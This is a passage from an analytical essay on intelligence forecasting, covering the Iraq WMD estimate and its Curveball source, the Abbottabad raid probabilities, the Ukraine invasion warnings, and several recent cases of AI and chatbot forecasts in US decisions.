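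Late in 2002 the head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans had lunch with a German intelligence officer, who told him that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be making things up. On 19 December one of his staff argued at a meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst defended him just as strongly, and the official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst, who he thought had mastered the case. His memorandum for the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, gave the reasons for believing Curveball before the reasons for doubting him. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify the reports. Bush cited the mobile plants in his State of the Union address the next day.

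The division head later said he had warned McLaughlin in person and had mentioned the problem to the CIA's director, George Tenet, on the eve of Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. McLaughlin and Tenet said they remembered no such warnings. The WMD Commission could not settle who was right, but it found that the criticism became less pointed as officials wrote it down and passed it up the chain. The CIA finally questioned Curveball itself in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew all his reports that May and suspected he had lied to get asylum. In 2011 he told The Guardian he had invented the story to help bring Saddam down.

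### How the doubts fell away

The estimate contained more doubt than its reputation suggests, but the doubt was poorly placed. The analysts twice told readers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before admitting, on page 13, that they knew even less about it than they had before the Gulf War. Few legislators read that far. The estimate was available to senators before they voted, but when The Hill asked them in 2007, only 22 said that they had read all of it, while 38 offices said that their senator had not or could not remember (The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*). The true number of readers may be lower, since by then senators had reason not to admit that they had voted unprepared. Congressional aides who guarded the classified copies had put it at no more than six.

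The public had only a short paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, which the CIA published on 4 October 2002. The classified version began "We judge that", and the analysts soon conceded that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. The opening of the public paper omits both the phrase and the concession. *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, in the Los Angeles Times, gives another example of a cut from the Senate's inquiry, an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile. Each cut was small, but the editing turned an uncertain opinion into a statement of fact.

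| | Classified estimate, 1 October 2002 | Public paper, 4 October 2002 | Powell's speech, 5 February 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence in general | An admission of large gaps | No such admission at the start | "Facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence" |
| The tubes | Dissents by the Energy and State Departments | Disagreement by unnamed specialists | Disagreement by "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" |
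| The mobile plants | Several sources, with no hint that nearly everything came from one | Presented as fact | An eyewitness account |

Powell, the secretary of state, was a former general whom many foreign governments trusted more than they trusted Bush. He had spent days at the CIA removing claims he thought weak, and he left out the claim about African uranium. But he could cut only what someone told him was doubtful. His account of the mobile plants came mainly from Curveball, as the National Security Archive notes. He also used claims from the exile group's informant, nine months after the Pentagon itself had warned about that informant. His wording on the tubes was worse than an omission, because it made the view of the American government's own centrifuge experts sound like an Iraqi excuse.

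The WMD Commission examined a sample of the short articles that the CIA gave Bush each morning and found that the headlines were more alarming than the text beneath them. Several articles on one subject could all rely on the same informant, and a busy reader would easily mistake the repetition for confirmation. But a summary of the estimate that Bush received did include the State Department's dissenting view that the evidence showed at most a limited nuclear effort.

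### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002. In the foreword, Tony Blair, the prime minister, wrote that some of Saddam's chemical and biological weapons could be ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. The underlying report came third-hand and apparently referred to short-range battlefield weapons. The dossier did not explain this, and some newspapers reported that Iraq could strike British bases in Cyprus within 45 minutes.

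A review under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, concluded in 2004 that the claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what it referred to. It found that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's national assessments, had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence, and that the dossier had left out the committee's warnings that this intelligence was thin. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, published in 2016, found that Blair had presented the threat with more certainty than the evidence justified. It also revealed that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had sent ministers reports from a new informant who described chemical agents stored in glass containers. An MI6 officer later noticed that the description resembled the Hollywood film *The Rock*.

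### Whether the estimate caused the war

The official inquiries put most of the blame on the analysts. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the main judgements were overstated or went beyond the underlying reports, and that the agencies had not properly explained their uncertainty to policymakers. The WMD Commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong". Neither body found that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, and the analysts denied being pressed. Butler and Chilcot likewise cleared Blair's office of improperly interfering with the dossier.

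These findings do not cover how policymakers used the intelligence. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the commissioners as saying they had no authority to investigate that. Pressure can also influence analysts without an order. Analysts said the approaching war had made them lean towards the worst case, because American soldiers would soon have to face whatever weapons Iraq had, but they did not tell their readers this.

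The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the change between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The timing only partly fits this. The agencies began raising their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, when Bill Clinton was president and Curveball had just started talking, and the argument about the tubes began in early 2001. But the change from saying Iraq could have germ weapons to saying it had them came during the campaign for war.

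There is better evidence that the most senior leaders had made up their minds before they saw the estimate. In July 2002 the head of MI6 returned from Washington and told Blair that officials there now saw war as inevitable, and that the intelligence was "being fixed around the policy". Blair wrote to Bush that month that he would be with him "whatever". On 26 August, five weeks before the agencies finished the estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney said in a speech that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The Senate committee's final report, in 2008, found that some of the administration's claims went beyond the agencies' assessments (Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*), notably on Saddam's supposed partnership with al-Qaeda.

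Leaders also treated unwelcome estimates differently. Robert Hutchings, who from 2003 to 2005 chaired the council that produced the estimates, recalled telling the administration in 2004 that the insurgency in Iraq was growing and that the American occupation was causing it. He said nobody on the policy side wanted to consider this (Pielke, *The Politicization of Intelligence*).

The October estimate therefore probably changed few minds in the White House. It mattered much more to those the White House needed to persuade, including Congress, the public and foreign governments, who could not inspect the evidence and had less reason to want a war. Analysts misled them, as did the officials who simplified the analysts' work, and Tenet contributed to both. According to The Bulwark, he assured Bush in December 2002 that the case was a "slam dunk". Tenet later said he meant only that the case would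 be easy to make to the public. The episode also damaged allies' trust, and some of them remembered it when Washington warned them in 2021 about a Russian invasion of Ukraine.

### New rules for estimates

The first reforms dealt with sources. The Pentagon's human intelligence service began reissuing every report from a known fabricator with a warning attached. Agencies that supplied informants' reports to a national estimate now had to review the informants' reliability first. The CIA gave its analysts fuller descriptions of informants, so they could tell several sources from one source repeating himself. McLaughlin announced in July 2004 that every national estimate would also go through a devil's advocate's review before publication (Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*). The WMD Commission encouraged this but called it an incomplete solution, since each analyst also needed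 to test the favoured theory against others from the start.

That December Congress created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies, and in 2007 the director issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for written analysis. Several of its rules address particular mistakes in the Iraq estimate. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, which would have required a fuller description of Curveball than "credible". They must explain what makes a judgement uncertain and separate evidence from assumptions, so that later papers do not repeat a guess as fact. They must also consider alternative explanations and point out when a judgement has changed since the last report.

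A 2015 revision assigned percentage ranges to words of likelihood, as Kent had wanted half a century earlier. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. The revision also tells analysts not to state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. The Iraq estimate had judged with moderate confidence that Saddam had no bomb yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009, and readers could not tell how much confidence applied to each claim.

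Britain made similar changes after Butler's review. The government appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis to set standards and training across departments, and MI6 strengthened its checks on informants and gave a senior officer responsibility for quality. British analysts now use a "probability yardstick" that also ties words to ranges of numbers, with gaps between the ranges so that no estimate falls on the boundary between two terms.

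Critics think the American standards are losing their force. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, warned that years of formal administration had raised the danger of a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". The directive lists relevance to the decision-maker only fifth among its nine standards. The article also complained that the rules for formatting endnotes are nearly as detailed as a publisher's style manual, while there is little guidance on pictures and digital displays, which can make thin evidence look certain. The author wants to modernise the standards and still regards them as the agencies' main advantage over commercial rivals. The article gives no figures on how often analysts merely go through the motions, so it is better evidence of a worry inside the profession than of a decline. The worry is reasonable, though, because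 a badly reasoned paper can meet every formatting rule, and a chatbot can now produce the standard format on request.

A larger gap is that the directive governs only what analysts write. Later speeches left out much of the doubt expressed in 2002, and no rule for analysts can make a president or a secretary of state repeat a dissent note.

### The compound in Abbottabad

By 2011, officials were presenting doubt to the president differently. In March, Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in the Abbottabad compound. According to *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014), which draws on several accounts of the discussion, the CIA's search leader said 95 percent and its deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. Most people were at about 80, and a few were as low as 40 or even 30. Michael Leiter, head of the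 National Counterterrorism Center, put the odds at about 40 percent in one meeting, according to a Washington Post report that emptywheel (2011) quotes. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute the lowest estimate to a red team that had reviewed the evidence with instructions to be sceptical. The occupant might instead have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

Obama was better informed than Powell had been in 2003, because the people who disagreed told him so directly. Morell explained that everyone had seen the same intelligence and that their judgments differed because of past experience. The Iraq estimate had made Morell wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence. But Obama found the numbers unhelpful, complaining of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty," and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation"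 on television, in a clip that WUSF (2014) rebroadcast.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama could have drawn more information from his advisers' differing estimates. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent, where red wins a prize. Someone who cannot tell the urns apart has a 60 percent chance of drawing red and should bet as if there were a single urn with 60 percent red marbles. Advisers' estimates can be averaged in the same way if they seem equally believable and rest on the same evidence. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent is about 69 percent. If some advisers deserve more trust, their estimates should get more weight. In the urn example, if the 80 percent urn were twice as likely as the other, the chance of drawing red would be 67 percent.

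Obama therefore gave the low figures more weight than the high ones when he settled on 50 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest two reasons. People tend to lower their estimate of a probability when they don't know it precisely, and they often say "fifty-fifty" merely because a question is hard. The consequences of a failed raid may give a leader excellent reasons for caution, but they don't make it less likely that bin Laden is in the house.

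It is less clear whether to discount the red team, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend. They argue that its instructions biased its figure downwards, but the search team's leader had spent years on the hunt and may have been biased the other way. Discarding both extremes leaves 60 and 80, which average 70, so this choice hardly affects the combined figure. As with Israel's devil's advocate office, the red team's reasons matter more than its number, because they could have led Obama to raise a question that nobody had asked.

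John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* raises a more basic objection, that Obama was not estimating the odds at all. On this reading, he meant that he would have to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and no arithmetic could change that. His television remark fits this view fairly well, since he went on to say that nobody could place bin Laden there definitively. But he still needed some rough idea of the odds, since he would surely not have sent helicopters into Pakistan for a 5 percent chance.

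Averaging cancels out differences in temperament, but it cannot remove an error that all the advisers share. In 2002, an average of the agencies' estimates of the likelihood that Iraq had germ weapons would have been very high and wrong, because nearly all of the agencies were relying on the informant Curveball. Allied services had made this worse by exchanging reports without identifying the informants, so one man's story could appear to come from several people.

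An average can also be too low when advisers hold different evidence. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts each start with a 5 percent estimate that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40. The average is 35, but neither analyst has taken account of the other's discovery. If the two discoveries are independent, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, puts the chance at about 84 percent. A leader who receives widely differing estimates should first ask whether the advisers have all seen the same evidence.

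The probability needed to justify the raid depends on how the harm of raiding the wrong house compares with the good of catching bin Laden. If the harm would be half as great as the good, the raid would be worthwhile at any chance above one in three, and every estimate from 40 to 95 percent would support it. If the harm would be one and a half times as great, the chance would have to exceed 60 percent, and the choice between 50 and 69 percent would determine whether to go ahead. Obama ordered the raid while believing the odds were about even, so his own threshold must have been lower than that, and his doubtful arithmetic did not change the decision.

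Friedman and Zeckhauser would have had the analysts combine their estimates and give the president one figure. This would have spared Obama some confusion, and the analysts knew more than he did about one another's strengths. But a single figure for Iraq's nuclear programme would have concealed that the CIA and the Energy Department had reached the same answer for incompatible reasons. It seems safer to give a leader the combined figure along with the main reasons the advisers with the lowest and highest estimates disagree with it.

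Friedman and Zeckhauser use "responsiveness" to mean how much an estimate might change with more work. To show how analysts could report it, they imagine three briefings that Obama might have received in April 2011. In each, the current estimate is a 70 percent chance that bin Laden is in the Abbottabad compound.

| Briefing | Where the estimate might stand in a month |
|---|---|
| No new information expected | 60, 70 or 80 percent, each equally likely |
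| Some information expected | 5 percent chance of learning that he is not there, 20 percent chance of falling to 50, 75 percent chance of rising to 80 |
| Decisive information possible | 15 percent chance of learning that he is not there, 35 percent chance of learning that he is, 50 percent chance of staying at 70 |

The possible results in each row must average 70, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise next month should raise it now. But the three briefings should lead to different decisions about waiting. For a president willing to act at any figure above 45 percent, a month's delay could not change the decision in the first case. It would have a 5 percent chance of preventing a raid on the wrong house in the second case and a 15 percent chance in the third. He would have to weigh that chance against the risk that bin Laden would leave.

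By late April Obama was close to the first case. He ordered the raid on 29 April, and American commandos found and killed bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in the early hours of 2 May.

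## The warnings of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, 2021–2022

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south. American and British intelligence officials had been forecasting an invasion for months, but many of the governments they warned did not believe them, partly because American and British agencies had been so wrong about Iraq in 2002. LRT's *Only Brits and Balts were onboard* (2022) summarises a Washington Post account, based on interviews with more than three dozen officials, in which only Britain and the Baltic states heeded Washington. The agencies also expected Kyiv to fall within days or weeks, but Russia never captured it.

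### What the agencies found

Russia had annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and backed separatists in the Donbas, Ukraine's eastern industrial region, ever since. In April 2021 American analysts saw large numbers of Russian troops moving towards the border. The Intercept (2022) reported that Russia did little to hide them. Russia later sent most of them home but left some soldiers and equipment behind, which would make the next build-up quicker. It was much harder to find out what Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, meant to do with the troops.

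That changed in the summer, when Western intelligence officers saw a small group of senior Russians planning an invasion of the whole country, according to BBC's *Ukraine*. In September Russia held a large exercise, Zapad-21, with Belarus. Important units stayed in Belarus afterwards with large stocks of ammunition, as Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner point out in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (2024).

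Advisers briefed President Joe Biden on the Russian plan in mid-October. *Out of the Shadows* (Frank Leith Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, reconstructs the briefing, which drew on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite pictures. The advisers expected an attack on several fronts in winter, when frozen ground would suit tanks. Two forces from the north would take Kyiv in a few days, and Russian military intelligence would eliminate Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, and install a friendly government. Some in the administration still thought Putin was only trying to intimidate Ukraine.

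In early November Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to tell Putin that Washington knew of his plans to invade. Some Russian officials first heard from Burns that their country might be serious about attacking. Burns came home believing that Putin had made up his mind. In December, though, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the intelligence showed that Putin had not yet decided. The two views can be reconciled, since a leader can favour a finished war plan long before he gives the order. Late in the year Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged an invasion "highly likely", which on the British probability yardstick means 80 to 90 percent.

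The agencies were less accurate about the date. Officials thought an attack was likely on 20 January, and then on 16 February. Gustafson and colleagues note that an attacker whose troops are in position can wait until a few hours beforehand to give the order, so there may be no date to discover. American analysts were also puzzled that Russian field commanders did not seem to know the plan. Just under a week before the invasion, Biden said he was "convinced" that Putin would attack.

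### What Washington and London told others

At the end of October Biden shared some of the intelligence with the British, French, German and Italian leaders at a summit in Rome. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In mid-November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's thirty ambassadors in Brussels, and several of them were sceptical. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, had warned Zelensky on 2 November, but Zelensky thought the warning too vague. When his foreign minister pressed American officials for details that month, they offered none. They were more specific by 12 January, when Burns told Zelensky in Kyiv that Russia intended to seize the airport at Hostomel, north-west of the capital, and fly in troops.

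Biden also decided to make some of the intelligence public. A team from several departments chose items that might spoil Russian plans, and intelligence officers decided which ones they could release without exposing a source. On 3 December officials gave The Washington Post a map with satellite photographs and an estimate that Russia might use 175,000 troops in an offensive early in 2022. Over the next two months they said that Russia had sent operatives to stage a fake attack on its own side and had recruited Ukrainian politicians for an occupation government. They also described a Russian plan to film a fake massacre with actors as mourners.

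These announcements were meant to make it harder for Moscow to present the war as self-defence, and officials who spoke to the BBC thought they had worked. It is hard to be sure, because if a staged attack never happens, publicity may have prevented it or Russia may never have intended to carry it out.

The agencies held back most of their raw material and the identity of their sources, because Russia would close off any source it could identify. This made the doubters hard to persuade. They accepted the troop numbers, which they could check against commercial satellite pictures, but they disagreed about Putin's intentions, and the Americans could not show them the best evidence of those.

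### Why Paris and Berlin doubted the warnings

The troops had a plausible explanation less alarming than a planned invasion. Russia had massed forces in the spring and then withdrawn most of them, as Egypt had done before the war of 1973. Some officials Haines briefed in Brussels thought Putin was holding an exercise or applying pressure, and others feared that a strong NATO reaction would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. They also pointed out that Ukraine itself had doubts.

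French and German officials argued that Russia did not have enough troops in place to occupy Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said his intelligence services had thought that conquest "would have a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Russia's losses were indeed heavy, and by August 2023 American officials estimated them at 300,000 casualties, including 120,000 dead.

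French analysts wrongly assumed that Putin saw the cost of the war as they did. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror imaging, or attributing one's own reasoning to an adversary. Kent's office had made much the same mistake over Cuba. Putin seems to have expected an easy victory. His forces had supplies for only about four days of fighting, and some soldiers packed dress uniforms for a parade. He had also made disagreement dangerous. Shortly before the invasion, he humiliated the head of his foreign intelligence service on television until the man endorsed recognising the separatist regions. To forecast his decision, the French needed to estimate what he thought the war would cost, and a better estimate of the real cost would not have helped them do that.

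Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Putin had not yet decided. American officials had been saying the same but thought an attack likely, whereas Kahl reportedly told Burns that it would not happen. Kahl was in Kyiv for talks when Russia invaded, and German special forces reportedly had to rescue him. In 2023 he said that the Americans and British had been a "little more courageous" in their assessments and had got the timing right after getting it wrong before. French military intelligence changed its view the evening before the attack, and its chief lost his post within weeks.

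The memory of Iraq's missing weapons made all this worse, because allies who could not inspect the evidence had to rely on the reputation of the people presenting it. But much of the Iraq case had depended on one informant, Curveball, while in 2021 intercepts, human sources and satellite pictures all supported the same conclusion. The allies could not verify that, but they could have asked how many independent kinds of source there were, and the Americans could probably have answered without naming anyone.

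Sullivan found a way round the disagreement. By late 2021, in Jones's account, the two camps had agreed that they could go on interpreting the intelligence differently as long as everyone began planning in case the Americans were right. In return, the United States would take diplomacy seriously. This was probably the most useful response to the dispute, because allies could accept the arrangement without believing the forecast. Planning took little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, so it made sense even if an invasion was as unlikely as the doubters thought.

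### Why Zelensky doubted them

Zelensky's own military intelligence agreed with the Americans. In November 2021 its chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said publicly that Russia would attack in January or February, and that Ukrainian estimates of the timing were "almost the same as our American colleagues". But Zelensky thought Putin was only making threats. When Biden told him that Kyiv was the likely target, he reportedly replied, "No they aren't."

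Zelensky also worried that the warnings were harming Ukraine. In January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging". The invasion scare may have cost the country more than $15 billion. He later said that if the government had spread chaos before the invasion, people would have fled and the Russians would have devoured the country.

Oleksii Reznikov, who was defence minister at the time of the invasion, made a similar argument in August 2026. He said he did not regret reassuring the public (Semerenko, 2026, *Усі дороги були б забиті*, "All the roads would have been clogged"). He added that he and Valery Zaluzhny, the commander-in-chief, had signed an order for army units to continue their exercises (Tregubova, *Резніков пояснив, чому влада у 2022 році публічно применшувала ризик вторгнення РФ*).

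This defence is weakened by the fact that the government, though calm in public, was not fully alert in private. Zaluzhny had wanted to mobilise faster, but political obstacles held him back. Zelensky said on a podcast in October 2026, "I didn't believe there would be a full-scale invasion," according to the Ukrainian news site NV. The admission reflects badly on him, so it is probably true. Fear of panic explains much of what he said in public that winter, but disbelief better explains why he did not do more.

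Another reason Zelensky gave was that his partners did not act as if they believed their own forecast. He told the BBC in 2023 that he had asked them for weapons and sanctions in advance, and that they had refused. Judging advisers partly by what they will risk on their advice is sensible, but here it misled him because Washington had other reasons for restraint. Biden wanted above all to avoid a war between the United States and Russia, and his administration worried that Moscow would treat help to Ukraine as a provocation.

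Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the Donbas and thought the Russian forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. When the invasion began, the Russians outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about twelve to one. They also surprised the defenders at Hostomel airport, six weeks after Burns had warned Zelensky about it. Moving more troops north would not have required Ukraine to announce publicly that it expected war.

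### The forecast that Kyiv would fall

American officials told journalists that Russia could overwhelm Ukraine's army relatively quickly but might struggle to hold the country. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. The Americans reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. He stayed, and the Russians gave up trying to take Kyiv and left the surrounding region about five weeks after invading.

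| Question | What American and British officials expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will Russia invade? | Yes, on several fronts, to replace the government | It did |
| When? | 20 January, then 16 February | 24 February |
| What reception does Moscow expect? | A welcome | Russian planners did expect one |
| How long will Ukraine hold out? | Days or weeks | Kyiv never fell |

The first and last questions called for different kinds of knowledge. Putin's plan already existed in 2021, on paper and in the conversations of a few people, so a spy or an intercept could reveal it. But hundreds of thousands of Ukrainians had yet to decide how hard they would fight. Kent had drawn the same distinction in his airfield example. Good access to Moscow may even have hurt the forecast of Ukrainian resistance, because Russian planners also expected a quick victory. Documents leaked in 2023 suggested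 that American intelligence knew more about Russia than about Ukraine.

Officials who expected Ukraine to collapse had different reasons. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his colleagues never doubted that Ukrainians would resist strenuously, but they thought Russia had too many soldiers and weapons. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who headed the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told senators that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight, which he called "a bad assessment". Analysts had also just watched Afghanistan's government fall to the Taliban, and may have overcorrected. Nor could they tell from counting Russian tanks how poorly Russian troops would use them.

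A source's record on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on another. Suppose an agency is right nine times in ten about an enemy's plans but only five times in ten about how battles will end. If it makes equal numbers of both forecasts, its combined record is 70 percent. A leader who relied on that figure would put too little trust in its next warning of an attack and too much in its next forecast of a battle. Allies made a similar mistake when they discounted the evidence on Ukraine because American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq. Zelensky could have made the opposite mistake on 24 February, when the Americans had just been proved right about the invasion. If he had therefore trusted their view of Ukraine's chances, he might have accepted their offer to evacuate him.

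The second forecast may also have done harm. Critics argue that Western governments would have sent more weapons sooner if their analysts had not overrated the Russian army. That seems plausible, since governments have little reason to arm a country they expect to fall in four days, but fear of provoking Russia would have limited the supplies anyway. Britain did send anti-tank weapons before the war. In *When Russia attacked, it felt like a political tsunami* (Freedman and Freedman, 2026), Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, who commanded Britain's armed forces from 2021 to 2025, credits "extraordinary intelligence" for the country's early commitment.

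The agencies regained some of the reputation they had lost over Iraq by being right about the invasion, but Gustafson and colleagues worry that officials then began to erode it. Some of the later public releases rested on intelligence of only medium or low confidence. One official said "It doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about ...", explaining that getting ahead of Putin mattered more.

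### The Rhombus Power claim

Rhombus Power, a private Silicon Valley contractor, also says that it predicted the invasion. It used generative AI to predict the full-scale invasion "with 80% certainty four months in advance", according to Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*. Its system draws on more than 5,000 streams of open data in 250 languages, including news and satellite images. Anshu Roy, the company's founder, gave a similar account in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023) and said that the analysis included local business transactions.

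*AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the American technology and security think tank SCSP, observes that reports of commercial AI systems predicting the events before the invasion have increased interest in using AI for early warning. But Bajak identifies the recipient of the forecast only as a US government client, and no official appears to have said publicly that it changed a decision. A large effect is unlikely, because four months before the invasion was late October 2021, and Biden's agencies had briefed him in detail in the middle of that month. At most, the forecast could have supported what he had already heard.

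Even that support is hard to assess, because Rhombus has not published the forecast or the reasoning behind it. French analysts had seen the same troops that the open data could show and read them as a bluff, so the forecast's value depends on how the system inferred Putin's intentions from them. An outsider cannot tell whether the 80 percent referred to a full invasion or to any Russian attack, what deadline it had, or whether it rose or fell before February. "Certainty" could also mean either the likelihood of an invasion or confidence in the evidence. Linda Weissgold, who ran the CIA's analysis until 2023, doubted that any president would accept being told that "the black box just told me so".

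Even if the forecast was exactly as the company describes, one success is weak evidence that its system is reliable. A well-calibrated system's 80 percent forecasts come true 80 percent of the time, while a worse system's might come true only half the time. Someone who thought Rhombus equally likely to have either system should, after one success, raise the chance that it has the better one from 50 percent to about 62 percent. Only a long record that included the failures could show which one it had. Rhombus says it also warns government customers of North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations, so it may well have such a record, but the public cannot see it.

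Successful forecasts also attract more attention than failed ones. *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that The Jerusalem Post asked four chatbots in February 2026 when the United States and Israel would strike Iran. Grok correctly said 28 February, while ChatGPT said 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March and Claude 7 or 8 March. The four chatbots named seven different days in total. If the strikes had been equally likely on any of the fourteen days after the Post's article appeared, there was an even chance that one of the chatbots would be right by luck.

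Rhombus may have better evidence from an earlier project. In 2019 the American military in Afghanistan began building Raven Sentry, an AI system that estimated the risk of Taliban attacks. The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* describes it as surprisingly accurate. *The Economist*, a notice by Gradient Consulting, which works for Rhombus, credits Rhombus with building it. The Taliban attacked often, so officers could compare many forecasts with what happened and judge how far to trust the next one. But a good record on Taliban attacks would not show that Rhombus could predict a decision by Putin, who had not told his own field commanders what they were about to do.

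## Two American decisions involving chatbots, 2025–2026

American special forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas before dawn on 3 January 2026. *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME profile (Cortellessa, 2026), describes a private Oval Office meeting the previous December between President Donald Trump and Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok. Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, and one question was how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture. Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive, deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate his downfall. People did celebrate after the raid, and officials said Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

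One unnamed official who was present gave the account of the session. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that TIME printed no response about Grok from the White House, Musk or his company. The official's account is fairly good evidence that the conversation happened, but weaker evidence of exactly what Trump asked.

### Whether the answer mattered

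Nothing made public shows that Grok's answer decided the operation. Trump described months of planning, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026), and the troops had practised on a model of Maduro's safe house. By the time of the meeting he was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats he accused of smuggling drugs, and in October he had confirmed authorising CIA operations in the country. So the chatbot did not give him the idea, though it may have made him a little more comfortable with it by leading him to expect cheering crowds.

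The claims about Grok's role grew stronger as people retold the story. On 1 October, a TechCrunch headline described Grok as "reportedly" encouraging Trump to capture Maduro. The next day, Euronews published *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026). By the end of the month, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) were writing to Trump that he had consulted Grok "but not Congress". According to TIME, Trump asked Grok for a forecast and got one. Predicting that people will celebrate is not the same as recommending an attack, and someone could accept the prediction and still think the raid illegal or reckless. The doubts in the 2002 Iraq estimate disappeared through similar small changes of wording.

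### What the celebrations confirmed

If Trump did conclude that Grok was ingenious, he repeated Croesus's mistake with an easier test. Croesus at least asked the oracles something they should not have been able to guess. Almost anyone who followed the news would have expected many people to be glad to see Maduro go. He had claimed victory in the July 2024 election although the opposition's copies of the tally sheets showed that he had lost heavily, and millions of Venezuelans had left the country during his rule. A correct answer was therefore very little evidence that Grok was a good adviser, because a bad one would probably have given the same answer.

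The wording also made Grok's forecast hard to prove wrong. Venezuela has about 28 million people, and "many" could mean a few thousand. Grok could have defended "likely" even if nobody had celebrated. A forecast that could be tested against events might have given a 70 percent chance that more than 50,000 people would gather in Caracas within a week to support the capture, and a 20 percent chance of a crowd that size against it.

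The apparent confirmation of Grok's forecast was also less clear than it looked. The House Democrats mention celebrations by exiles in the United States, many of whom had left because of Maduro. Within days of the raid, AFP's *Musk reshares AI-generated Venezuelan celebration clip after US military operation* (2026) reported that a video of Venezuelans weeping with gratitude, which Musk had reposted on X, was not authentic and showed signs of AI generation. TIME reported real celebrations in the streets, and there is no good reason to doubt them. But anyone who judged Grok's forecast by what appeared on X would not have had independent corroboration, because Musk owns both.

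The president questioned Grok for hours, and the public knows of one prediction that came true. If Grok made others, nobody outside the room can tell how many were wrong.

The harder and more important question was who would govern Venezuela afterwards. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with Trump's support, so most of the old government stayed in place. That January, the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had concluded in a classified assessment that senior figures in Maduro's government, including Rodríguez, were best able to keep order. On this question, Trump seems to have acted in line with an ordinary intelligence assessment.

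Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, argued in 2026 that there are limits to what AI can predict. Venezuela illustrates one of them. Public opinion about Nicolás Maduro, who had ruled since 2013, had left a large written record, which a language model can summarise well. But whether a few generals would fight, flee or make a deal on the night of the raid depended on choices they had not yet made. More data about Venezuelans' opinions would not have revealed those choices, just as good intelligence from Moscow did not reveal how hard Ukrainians would fight in 2022.

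### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the episode.

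According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the incident began when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence had come from Special Operations Command Pacific, the command's branch in Hawaii. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) instead places the analyst in that branch. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, and sent the report out.

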